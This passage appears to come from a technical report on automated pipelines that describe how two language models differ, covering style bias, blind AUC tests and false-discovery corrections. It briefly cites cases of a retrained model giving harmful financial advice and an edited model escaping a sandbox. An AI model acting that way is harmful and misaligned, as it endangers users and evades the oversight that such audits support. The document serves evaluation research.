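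Humor is therefore probably missing from the STEM list because the models differ less in humor when they answer technical questions. Clear structure, which appears only on the writing list, is harder to explain because the fixed list has no axis for formatting. The models may format technical answers more similarly, or GPT-4o may not have suggested clear structure as an axis in the STEM run.

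## Why do descriptions concentrate on style and length?

Length, layout and tone appear in nearly every description discussed so far, although a developer may care far more about whether a model gives dangerous advice. Describers may simply like making such remarks, but most pipelines would favor them even if the describer had no preference. (Style here means the form of an answer, including its length, layout, wording and tone. Content means what the answer claims, recommends or refuses to do.)

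### How the pipeline favors style

Suppose model A differs from model B in four ways. It writes longer answers, uses more headings, has a warmer tone and occasionally recommends reckless investments. A developer runs a pipeline like VibeCheck, whose describer reads 20 pairs of answers in four batches of five. The frequencies and accuracies below are invented. The combined score is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which corresponds to VibeCheck's separability.

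| Difference | Frequency | Accuracy | Chance that a batch of five contains it | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% | 0.81 |
| More headings | 70% | 85% | 99.8% | 0.49 |
| Warmer tone | 60% | 75% | 99.0% | 0.30 |
| Reckless investment advice | 2% | 100% | 9.6% | 0.02 |

Even a batch of five pairs will show the differences in style. By the sampling formula, though, there is about a two-thirds chance that none of the 20 pairs contains the reckless advice. If the advice does appear, it may still be dropped during merging, because VibeCheck keeps the axes that came up most often across batches. Length could come up in all four batches, but there is only about a 5% chance that two or more contain reckless advice.

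VibeCheck then drops any axis with a separability below 0.05. Reckless advice has a separability of 0.02, so it would fail even if GPT-4o had proposed it and the verifiers had judged every case correctly. A larger sample wouldn't help, because a behavior that appears in fewer than 5% of pairs can't reach the threshold. VibeCheck also sorts its final list by separability, so length would come first.

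The later rounds do little to reveal rare behavior, although they are meant to find what the first one missed. In these rounds, the describer reads only pairs that the statistical model got wrong. If A recommends a reckless investment in a long answer full of headings, the statistical model will probably classify the pair correctly from A's style, so the describer won't see it. VibeCheck also starts another round only if it has more misclassified pairs than a round uses, normally 20. When two models format their answers very differently, there may be too few.

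Content can also be harder to verify. Dunlap and colleagues give an example in which the models were asked which way the parabola x = ay² opens when a is negative. GPT-4 correctly answered left and Llama 3 answered down, but the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judged Llama 3's answer more technically accurate. Mistakes like this pull the score of a true claim about accuracy toward zero.

It is less clear whether verifiers agree more about style than about content. In VibeCheck's results, the kappa for agreement between verifiers was 0.90 for labeled steps in math answers and 0.64 for bold and italics, but only 0.50 for response length and 0.32 for personal pronouns, although a simple program could count both. It was 0.53 for comments on ethics. These figures cover only axes that passed the tests, so they can't show whether the discarded axes were mostly about content.

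The verifier's instructions in Kempf and colleagues' pipeline may also favor style. Gemini, the verifier, is told to prefer consistent evidence from the whole answer over small details, and explicit signs over implicit ones. Formatting usually affects the whole answer, while dangerous advice may take up only one sentence. Gemini must also apply several tie-breakers before it may answer that neither model fits the hypothesis, so a slight difference in layout can decide the verdict.

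This preference for style can make descriptions look more stable. In the invented example, nearly every run could report longer answers and more headings. But if two separate samples of 20 pairs were drawn, reckless advice would appear in exactly one sample 44% of the time. A describer that reported only style would therefore have lower theme churn than one that also mentioned the advice whenever it saw it.

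### Length and layout in published descriptions

When Dunlap and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's answers with people's, three of VibeCheck's top ten axes were about length or detail. The prompt for merging axes gives "level of detail" as an example of information that two axes might share, but GPT-4o kept all three. Human readers of the same data also noticed style. Their list included organization, formality and emotion, and it mentioned length only once.

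The comparison of GPT-4o with Llama 3 405B on math problems yielded only five axes, all about presentation: labeled steps, headings, conciseness, the amount of intermediate working, and the use of mathematical notation. In one problem that reduces to 48 minus 24, Llama put a heading above each step and explained the order of operations twice, while GPT-4o just did the arithmetic.

These five axes identified the model with 97% accuracy. At that rate, VibeCheck would misclassify about 13 of the 436 problems, which is too few for another round, and the team had not planned one. The comparison also included only problems that both models had solved, so the describer could not report a difference in correctness.

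Kempf and colleagues publish the frequency and accuracy of individual hypotheses, so style and content can be compared on real data. The table shows some of their results for the Qwen model retrained on risky financial advice and for the newer of two Gemini versions. Three language models rated how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5, and the combined scores are calculated with the formula above.

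| Model | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.73 | 1.67 |
| Qwen | States false or unsupported information | 39.1% | 71.3% | 0.17 | 3.33 |
| Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| Gemini | Uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 0.35 | 1.00 |
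| Gemini | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Shorter answers have a combined score more than 20 times that of harmful advice. With VibeCheck's threshold, the developer would have learned about the shorter answers but not the harmful advice. The harmful advice was reported here because the describer read all 1,000 pairs and the team didn't require a minimum combined score, so a pipeline can avoid much of the problem this way.

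Sorting by interest would put the Qwen model's false information above its short answers, but the ratings depend heavily on wording and partly on the rating prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to penalize purely stylistic hypotheses unless they clearly matter, which partly explains the low scores for tables and headings. As for wording, the plain statement about harmful advice scored 2.67, but the autoencoder method's odder hypothesis about connecting words in harmful sentences scored 4.33, so a developer who read only the highest-rated hypotheses would have seen that one instead.

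Kempf and colleagues also tried running one target model's answers through both target models and comparing the probabilities that each assigned to the next token. They looked for places where both models were fairly certain but disagreed strongly. From each of these places, they generated 20 short continuations per model and had a language model describe the differences.

Most of what the search found was formatting. When asked for an anniversary message, for example, the newer Gemini version began all 20 continuations with a heading, while the older version began all 20 with bold text. This suggests that the emphasis on style comes partly from the target models and not only from the describer. But the search also favors habits that a model follows almost automatically. A model can phrase risky advice in many ways, so its next token will rarely be as predictable as a heading mark.

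### Style differences are real

Many of these findings are true, though they may be dull, and some are easy to check without a language model. Kempf and colleagues searched the Gemini answers for table markup and found that the share containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The retrained Qwen model's average output fell from 496 tokens to 68, a serious change for anyone who relies on the explanations.

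Style also affects which answers users vote for, so a description without it would omit something they notice. Dunlap and colleagues found that people on Arena tended to prefer answers with humor and formatted highlights, both of which Llama 3 used more than its rivals. They think these preferences could explain part of Llama 3's high ranking.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how accurately a classifier can identify which model wrote an answer. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and tested it on new answers, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier each time.

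| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting marks only, with the text masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Models can be identified quite well from their word choice alone or their formatting alone. But accuracy stays above 91% even after paraphrasing or translation removes much of the original wording, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as in style.

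That conclusion depends on the definition of style. A good paraphrase keeps the number of points in an answer, their order and the amount of detail, all of which many readers would count as style. A one-paragraph summary removes much of this, and accuracy drops to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times chance, so some difference in content probably remains, but the experiment can't show how much of the 91% comes from content.

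Sun and colleagues also had a language model describe how ChatGPT and Claude differ. It produced five points for each, on tone, word choice, opening lines, formatting and content. Even on content, it mostly described quantity, with rich detail in ChatGPT's answers and only the essentials in Claude's. Both lists cover the same five topics in the same order, so the model's instructions may have determined much of what it described.

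Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer comparing two versions of her own model might therefore find fewer differences in style than one comparing models from different companies, though she might still find some, as in the comparison of the two Gemini versions.

### Testing descriptions without the style

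Yang and colleagues tested whether written summaries of models remain useful after the style is removed from the models' answers. As in their other tests, a guesser had to match two models to their answers on a short quiz. It received either the summaries or a few example answers from each model, usually four. A third method used neither and attributed the better quiz result to the model with the higher overall score. The table shows the accuracy before any change to the answers.

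| Topic | Example answers | Summaries | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| High school physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Consent to harmful changes in its goals | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The example answers did much better on the last two topics, which come from a set of questions about AI risk. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, which their summaries were meant to avoid. Some models regularly used telltale phrases such as "As an AI language model".

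The researchers then removed the style from the quiz answers. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the answers on school subjects. Paraphrasing left too many telltale phrases in the answers about AI risk, so the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the option the model had chosen. The guesser's accuracy fell much more with example answers than with summaries, and the summaries now gave the best results.

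The result on AI risk is good evidence that a description can capture more than style, since a bare choice between options has no tone or layout. The evidence from school subjects is weaker because picking the stronger model did nearly as well as reading the summaries, so much of the useful information in the summaries may have been which model was better. The paraphrased answers may also have kept some style, as the results of Sun and colleagues suggest. If the example answers kept their original wording, they would have matched the rewritten quiz answers less well, which would exaggerate the drop for the example answers.

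The developer could test hypotheses the same way, by having the verifier score each one on the original held-out answers and again on paraphrased copies. If "A is more enthusiastic" fails on the copies, it probably depends on wording and punctuation. "A recommends riskier investments" should still hold, as long as the paraphrase preserves the advice.

### Do verifiers favor longer answers?

A verifier could add to the problem if it mistakes length for substance. Most evidence comes from judges that decide which of two answers is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favored the longer answer, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude leaned toward the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was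 cut off, all five chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

No single length bias applies to every verifier. Clear criteria may also reduce length bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), judges used a detailed rubric, and extra wordiness had little effect on their scores, while factual errors lowered them sharply. Tone can also mislead judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for confident, authoritative writing, even when it is wrong, among judges' known biases.

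These results don't apply directly to verifiers, which check whether an answer fits a hypothesis rather than whether it is good. A judge that is biased toward long answers could still correctly confirm that A's answers are shorter. Length bias is a greater risk for hypotheses such as "A is more thorough" or "A is more helpful", where the verifier might count padding as substance.

The developer can test her verifier by giving it an answer and a copy padded with filler. It should rate the padded copy as longer. If it also rates the copy as more thorough or more careful about risk, it is responding to length.

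### Ways to reduce the emphasis on style

The simplest remedy is to tell the describer to put content first, as Pope and colleagues do. Even with this instruction, GPT-5 still reported some differences in style, such as the edited model's clinical voice. Pope and colleagues tested the pipeline without the diversification instruction but not without the content-first instruction, so the effect of putting content first is unclear. The instruction also can't reveal behavior missing from the sample or stop a threshold from rejecting rare differences.

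Paraphrasing all the answers before the describer reads them is a stronger measure. It removes most formatting and stock phrases, but the classifier results suggest that much of each model's character would remain. Summaries would remove more, including differences in length, but they might also drop the one sentence that matters in a long answer. The rewriting model could also soften dangerous advice or correct an error. The developer should therefore check any surprising result against the original answers and search the originals for serious problems.

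She could instead make the answers similar in length, for example by asking the target models for short ones. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller open models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. Both requests also change the behavior under study. For example, a model limited to 100 words may leave out warnings it would normally give.

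Another way to control for length is to compare only pairs of answers that happen to have similar lengths. This doesn't change the models' behavior, but it may discard most of the data. If one model averages 68 tokens and the other 496, the few matching pairs will probably come from unusual prompts, such as requests for a single word.

Removing differences in length doesn't remove other differences in style. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compared how well pairs of models predicted the words of the same existing documents, so neither model could write more than the other. It still found differences in how well the models predicted formatting and sentence structure, and larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular speech. The method works with single words in context, so it is good at finding such details but less suited to finding broad habits like giving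 risky advice.

Statistical control keeps all the answers and asks whether a hypothesis still helps to identify the model once length is known. VibeCheck already predicts the model from verifier scores, so the developer could add the difference in length to the same kind of equation:

log-odds that the first answer is A's = b₀ + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (verifier's score)

If b₂ is close to zero, the hypothesis adds little to what length already predicts. A simpler check is to compare accuracy over all pairs with accuracy over pairs of similar length. Suppose "A is more thorough" is right in 80% of all applicable pairs but in only 52% of those where the lengths differ by less than 10%, while for "A gives more warnings" the figures are 70% and 68%. The thoroughness claim is then mostly another way of saying that A writes more, but the warnings claim is almost as accurate when the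 responses are similar in length.

Controlling for length can also remove too much. If A's answers are longer because they contain more warnings, controlling for length will make the warnings look less important. If length alone almost always identifies the model, little data is left for estimating the effect of anything else. No such control is reported for any of the three main pipelines.

Length and formatting are also easy to measure without a describer. The developer could count words, headings, tables and bold text with a short program, report those figures separately, and tell the describer that she has them. That would leave more room in the description for content. She would still need to keep hypotheses about rare behaviors out of any ranking by combined score, since such a ranking would place even a perfectly accurate warning about harmful advice below a slight difference in tone.

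## What does accuracy on held-out outputs show?

The developer has to decide which of a description's claims to believe, whether they are about headings or harmful advice. Nobody has a list of the true differences between A and B to check the claims against, but she can test whether a claim helps to identify which model wrote each held-out answer.

### The case for prediction

This test is useful mainly because a claim can fail it. If model A is no more cautious than model B in general, sorting unlabeled answers by caution will separate the models no better than chance. Without the test, a reader who sees a few cautious answers from A will probably accept the claim that "A is more cautious", which sounds plausible for almost any pair of models.

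The test also doesn't require people to agree on the right description. Zhong and colleagues' system described the film reviews and plot summaries correctly, and held-out texts would have supported its description. That description would count as a mistake if the standard were closeness to what a human wrote.

Testing a description on new answers also exposes differences that arose by chance. Suppose two models each end 30% of their answers with a question. If a describer reads 20 answers from each, there is about a 6% chance that the number ending with a question differs by six or more, such as nine against three. A describer that checked a hundred traits like this would find about six such gaps between two identical models. It could support each one with examples, but most of the gaps would disappear in a new set of answers.

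### Prediction as a test of explanations

The idea predates the current describers. Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's behavior on new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses this standard to train models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing the word "bomb" and no others. That is a poor policy, but an explanation that states the rule is useful because it tells people when to expect a refusal.

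*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests simulatability with yes-or-no questions on 12 safety topics, such as power seeking and harmful requests. To predict how likely a small open model was to answer yes to a new question, GPT-4 first read ten similar questions and the model's answers, with or without explanations of those answers. Mills and colleagues reason that a fully faithful and complete explanation would make accurate prediction possible, so an explanation that doesn't help must be unfaithful or incomplete. However, an explanation can help and still be incomplete.

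Mills and colleagues concluded that no explanation method outperformed the control. For one model, the average prediction error (where 0 is perfect) was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with four kinds of explanation. For the other model, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. GPT-4 predicted better when it received explanations known to be true, so the problem was probably the explanations and not GPT-4's ability to use them.

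Newer models do better, at least on other tasks. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, the team divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

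normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% after normalizing.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoids taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve. The explanation sounded like a general principle, and only the swapped case showed that the model didn't follow it.

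*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar before-and-after test with people as well as language models. The "before" condition is needed because a predictor can do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier had gotten half of the test cases right, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, a predictor that knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7, apparently because it made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations improved the scores little.

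Hiding the category names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels like "Class_1" and included a dummy explanation that only stated which category each label stood for. It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real explanation method in that comparison.

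When a test compares two target models under neutral labels, the verifier should score 0.5 without a hypothesis, because the labels "Model 1" and "Model 2" give it no information about which model wrote which answer. That score serves as the baseline. The second loophole remains, however. The hypothesis "Model 1 sounds like Claude" could easily pass if the verifier can identify Claude's writing, but the developer would learn almost nothing about behavior from it.

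### How the blind test works

In the test by Pope and colleagues, the verifier uses the hypothesis to score how closely unlabeled answers match Model 1, with equal numbers of answers from each model. If the hypothesis is useful, Model 1's answers should tend to score higher.

The AUC measures this tendency. Suppose three answers from Model 1 score 80, 60 and 55, and three from Model 2 score 70, 40 and 30. Model 1's answer scores higher in seven of the nine pairs that take one answer from each model, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie would count as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so a verifier that gives high scores to everything can still get a perfect AUC.

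With only six answers, chance alone could produce an AUC as high as 0.78. The Mann-Whitney test gives the probability of a result at least this good by chance, called the p-value. If the scores had nothing to do with the models, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to belong to Model 1. Four of the 20 possible sets of three give an AUC of at least 7/9 (0.78), so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.2. Researchers commonly require a p-value of 0.05 or less.

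With larger samples, a formula replaces the counting. For N judgments, half on each model's answers, the AUC of a useless hypothesis varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((N + 1) / (3N²)) ≈ 1/√(3N)

Halving the error takes four times as many judgments. The table shows the effect on the experiments by Pope and colleagues. The strict threshold is a p-value of 0.05/135, for an analysis with 135 hypotheses. They use it for planning, and their actual rule is usually more lenient. The values for a single test come from the same formula. The last column gives the average AUC of the weakest hypothesis that passed in each prompt bank.

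| Experiment | Judgments per hypothesis | Standard error | Smallest significant AUC, single test | Smallest significant AUC, strict threshold | Weakest AUC that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted traits | 80 | 0.065 | 0.607 | 0.719 | Not reported |
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 0.053 | 0.587 | 0.679 | 0.593–0.618 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 0.041 | 0.567 | 0.638 | 0.577–0.595 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0.029 | 0.548 | 0.598 | 0.569–0.570 |

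These are the smallest observed AUCs that count as significant, and a hypothesis needs a higher true AUC to pass reliably. If its true AUC is exactly at the threshold, it will pass only about half the time, so two equally good tests of it would often give different results. To have an 80% chance of passing the strict threshold, a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.65 needs 264 judgments, and one with a true AUC of 0.62 needs 412. By the same formula, the hypothesis about the edited model escaping a sandbox, whose AUC is 0.584, would need about 840.

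The test is also one-sided, so a hypothesis with its direction reversed fails even if the difference is real. This happened on TruthfulQA, the bank of common misconceptions. Pope and colleagues report that GPT-5 sometimes described the kinds of errors each model made without making the direction clear, and the verifier then got the models backwards. The average AUC on this bank was 0.47 for the unlearned model.

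### Why many hypotheses need a correction

At a threshold of 0.05, a useless hypothesis passes one time in 20. That is tolerable for one hypothesis, but if a pipeline tests 135 useless ones, nearly seven will pass on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be over 99.9%. A developer comparing two copies of the same model could get a list of seven "statistically significant" differences.

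Dividing the threshold by the number of hypotheses makes even one false pass unlikely, but it also rejects many true claims. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which Pope and colleagues use, has a more modest goal. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported hypotheses that are false, in their case to 5%. The rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

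p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i / M) × 0.05

where i is its place in the order and M is the number of hypotheses. That hypothesis passes, along with all those before it.

For the distilled model, an average of 108 of the 135 hypotheses on the personality prompts passed. The cutoff for the 108th p-value is 108/135 × 0.05 = 0.04. If all 135 hypotheses were useless, about 5.4 (5% of 108) would have p-values below 0.04 by chance. With 120 judgments, a p-value of 0.04 corresponds to an AUC of 0.593, which is also the lowest AUC that passed on these prompts.

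This rule affects stability because the AUC a hypothesis needs to pass depends on how many others pass. A hypothesis about the distilled model with an AUC of 0.60 passes easily if most of the others in its list do, but it would need 0.679 if it were the only real difference in the list. For the edited model, an average of 41 hypotheses passed, with a standard deviation of 12. The threshold would be about 0.594 with 29 passing and about 0.584 with 53, so a hypothesis with an AUC of 0.59 would fail in the first case and pass in the second.

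### Betting against a hypothesis

Many systems that search for behavior patterns have no such correction. Madras and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how much this matters. They had language models search for patterns in a single target model, on five narrow tasks:

- when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English
- when it answers without hedging words
- when an image model favors certain colors for cats
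- when it draws people as right-handed
- when it can complete a half-drawn symmetrical pattern

Five search methods were tested without statistical safeguards. The simplest prompts the target model to describe its own behavior. Two others send queries across fixed categories, one of them with repeated samples. The fourth, adaptive red teaming, generates new edge-case queries based on earlier answers. The fifth uses an investigator agent that keeps a running log.

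To estimate how many findings were false, the team tested each one again on 100 new queries. If a finding is false, its new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the false findings should have p-values above 0.5. Doubling the number of findings above 0.5 therefore estimates how many are false. This gave the overall rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for the uncorrected methods, although the estimates for individual tasks ranged from 0.08 to 1.00.

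Some of the false findings were badly wrong. One claimed that the image model gpt-image-2 falls below 90% accuracy on dense patterns such as mazes and snowflakes, based on the model's answer when asked about its weaknesses. In the retest, the model completed 99 of 100 correctly.

The correction they tried uses e-values. An e-value can be thought of as the amount a bettor ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis, the claim that nothing unusual is going on. The odds are set so that the bettor can't expect to make money if the claim is true. Ending up with $50 would be strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of reaching that amount if it were true is at most 1 in 50.

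The formula κp^(κ−1) converts a p-value into an e-value, where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes about 0.7, slightly below the neutral value of 1. Evidence is easy to add in stages because e-values from successive batches of queries can be multiplied. If a second batch also gives an e-value of 5, the combined e-value is 25.

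The rule for choosing which hypotheses to report resembles Benjamini-Hochberg. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, it reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least K/(kα). For 20 hypotheses and a target of 0.1, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 200, while ten discoveries each need at least 20. Unlike the standard Benjamini-Hochberg rule, this one guarantees the target rate however strongly the hypotheses depend on one another. This could matter for a developer who tests "A is longer" and "A is more detailed" on the same answers. Dependence is less of a concern for Pope and colleagues, who test each topic's hypothesis on separate held-out prompts.

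Madras and colleagues spent half of each method's query budget on the search and the other half on testing its findings with new queries. The table shows the results with and without the correction, along with two methods that build the test into the search. "True findings" is the average number of findings per run that passed the retest.

| Method | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images | True findings, text | True findings, images |
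|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.93 → 0.01 | 0.67 → 0.19 | 1.04 → 0.51 | 3.63 → 2.42 |
| Fixed categories | 0.70 → 0.02 | 0.67 → 0.07 | 1.26 → 0.31 | 1.98 → 1.28 |
| Fixed categories, repeated samples | 0.63 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.10 | 2.19 → 1.47 | 2.62 → 1.41 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.51 → 0.10 | 3.14 → 2.62 | 3.65 → 2.68 |
| Investigator agent | 0.27 → 0.02 | 0.53 → 0.10 | 4.01 → 3.03 | 3.53 → 2.38 |
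| Built-in test, number of hypotheses fixed in advance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| DISCO | 0.00 | 0.01 | 7.11 | 6.92 |

The correction brought most rates close to or below the target of 0.1, but it also removed 36% of the true findings on average. It worked worst on handedness, where four of the five methods still had rates of 0.17 to 0.29. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses there were too loosely worded to test properly.

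Part of the loss comes from having to fix K before the search begins. If the developer allows for 30 hypotheses and tests only 10, the threshold is three times higher than necessary. DISCO, the team's own method, uses the number actually tested. In each round, it either tests an existing hypothesis further or introduces a new one. It stops testing a hypothesis after three rounds, or sooner if its e-value reaches 50.

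Choosing K after seeing the results would normally undermine the guarantee. To avoid this, one version of DISCO tells the model that picks the next hypothesis only whether the evidence so far is weak, moderate or strong, and never shows it the target's answers. Another version gives that model more information but applies a stricter correction. The table averages the results of the two versions.

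DISCO found more true patterns than any of the five search methods, even when those methods were run without a correction. Much of this advantage seems to come from testing during the search. A simpler built-in test, which reports a hypothesis as soon as its e-value is high enough, found 7.86 true patterns on text and 5.92 on images. Its measured false discovery rate was 0.01, but this rate is not guaranteed to stay low.

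Even when the rate of false findings is low, the number of true patterns found can vary with the searching model. On the recipe task, DISCO found 7.69 true patterns per run with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 5.97 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.09 with GPT-4o.

The exact rates may not carry over to the developer's comparison of A and B, because each search covered one narrow subject in one target model, and the model that proposed the hypotheses also wrote the retest queries. But the results are a good reason to distrust any list of behaviors that a language model compiled from examples without testing the list on new examples.

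### What a pass means

Pope and colleagues had planted the traits, so they could check whether hypotheses that passed the blind test were also correct. On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses in each run passed, but only 65% named the planted trait. Those that named it had an average AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the rest, and the gap was wider on prompts about other topics (0.92 against 0.82). A higher AUC was therefore a sign of a better description. The hypotheses that missed the trait usually described something related but less specific.

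AUC doesn't track a conventional questionnaire, either. The personality prompts come from a benchmark that measures how likely a model is to agree with each statement. After distillation, the model's agreement with narcissistic statements barely changed (by 0.04), but the hypothesis about how it discusses them had an AUC of 0.90. Across all the topics, how much agreement changed was almost unrelated to AUC. Pope and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods measure different things, which is reasonable, since a model can agree with a statement as much as before but discuss it very differently. It also means that the questionnaire can't confirm the hypotheses.

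For the false discovery rate, a hypothesis is "false" only if it doesn't help the verifier separate the two sets of answers. The 5% limit covers only these hypotheses, so a statement that separates the models for the wrong reason counts as a true discovery. The size of the AUC matters as well as whether a hypothesis passes, because with enough judgments even a slight tendency becomes statistically significant. At an AUC of 0.58, the verifier still puts 42% of pairs in the wrong order.

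The result is also specific to the test conditions. In the case studies, the target models were compressed copies giving short answers, and another verifier might have passed a different set of hypotheses. If "A gives more warnings" passes, the developer can conclude that this statement helps this verifier tell these models apart on prompts like these.

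## Can a description predict well and still be unreliable?

Passing the blind test doesn't guarantee that a description's statements are true of the models or that an equally good analysis would find them again. The developer needs both before she can rely on the description.

### Rival descriptions with the same score

Suppose A's answer is longer than B's in 80% of 1,000 held-out pairs, and also more hedged in 80%. One run produces the description "A gives longer answers" and another produces "A hedges more". Both descriptions are 80% accurate, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

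But A's hedging could have two explanations. A may hedge as often per sentence as B and simply write more sentences, or A may hedge more at any length. The developer can find out by checking the 100 pairs whose answers are about equally long (the numbers are invented):

| Hypothesis | All 1,000 pairs | 900 pairs of different length | 100 pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives longer answers | 800 (80%) | 750 (83%) | 50 (50%) |
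| A hedges more, if hedging only reflects length | 800 (80%) | 750 (83%) | 50 (50%) |
| A hedges more, if A hedges more at any length | 800 (80%) | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

The reason A hedges more than B matters if users complain about the hedging. If A hedges more only because its answers are longer, asking it for shorter ones should help. If A hedges more at any length, its shorter answers will still contain more hedging than equally short ones from B.

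Very different models can fit the same data. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. Suppose a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of them usually predict almost equally well. Breiman illustrates this with three equations whose errors are within 1% of each other. The only variable that appears in more than one of them has a weight of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

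A describer with room for five of 30 true differences can choose from 142,506 possible lists. If many of them predict almost equally well, a slight change can alter which one it picks. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the data, the resulting decision tree could look quite different and still have almost the same test error. Training a small neural network 100 times from random starting points led to 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Near-ties like these could explain why a description changes between runs while its accuracy stays the same. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well, would prevent researchers from determining which model generated the data.

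D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image recognition, language processing and medical prediction. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. When they varied arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, held-out performance didn't change, but the resulting predictors behaved differently on "stress tests", which check for specific weaknesses.

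Their three kinds of stress test would also work for descriptions. A stratified test compares results across subgroups, such as pairs of similar length. A shifted test uses data from a different source, such as a new prompt bank. A contrastive test changes one thing about an input, for example by adding a word limit to a prompt to see whether A still hedges more.

If the developer in the example only wants to know what the outputs look like, she can reasonably report both hypotheses, since both describe them accurately. But to reduce the hedging, she needs to know which explanation is right, and she can't learn that from ordinary held-out pairs.

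### How much of the score comes from the verifier

No published study appears to have collected many equally accurate descriptions of the same two language models. Kempf and colleagues came close by comparing two methods that had similar average accuracy but reported partly different behaviors.

The best evidence on whole lists comes from a related task, explaining which of two answers people prefer. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied lists of principles that a language model proposes after reading pairs of answers and people's choices between them. They tested each list by using it to predict choices in held-out pairs. They found that different ways of discovering principles can produce lists that predict equally well but differ substantially in meaning.

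They also kept the principles fixed and changed how they used them. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle that applied to a pair counted as one vote, and the majority decided the answer. The language model was right in 64.5% of pairs and the majority vote in 60.7%. Although these scores are fairly close, the two methods made the same choice in only 73.4% of pairs. These figures imply that both were right in about 49% of pairs and both wrong in about 24%.

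Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the language model applying the list, which can add missing criteria and settle conflicts using its own preferences. After they discarded weak principles and rewrote borderline ones, the majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the language model's 65.5%. Part of the language model's original advantage therefore probably came from making up for poor principles.

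Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both classified a principle as applicable, they matched on which answer it favored about 72% of the time. A repeat run of one model matched its first run 80.5% of the time, so randomness accounts for much of the disagreement between models, but not all.

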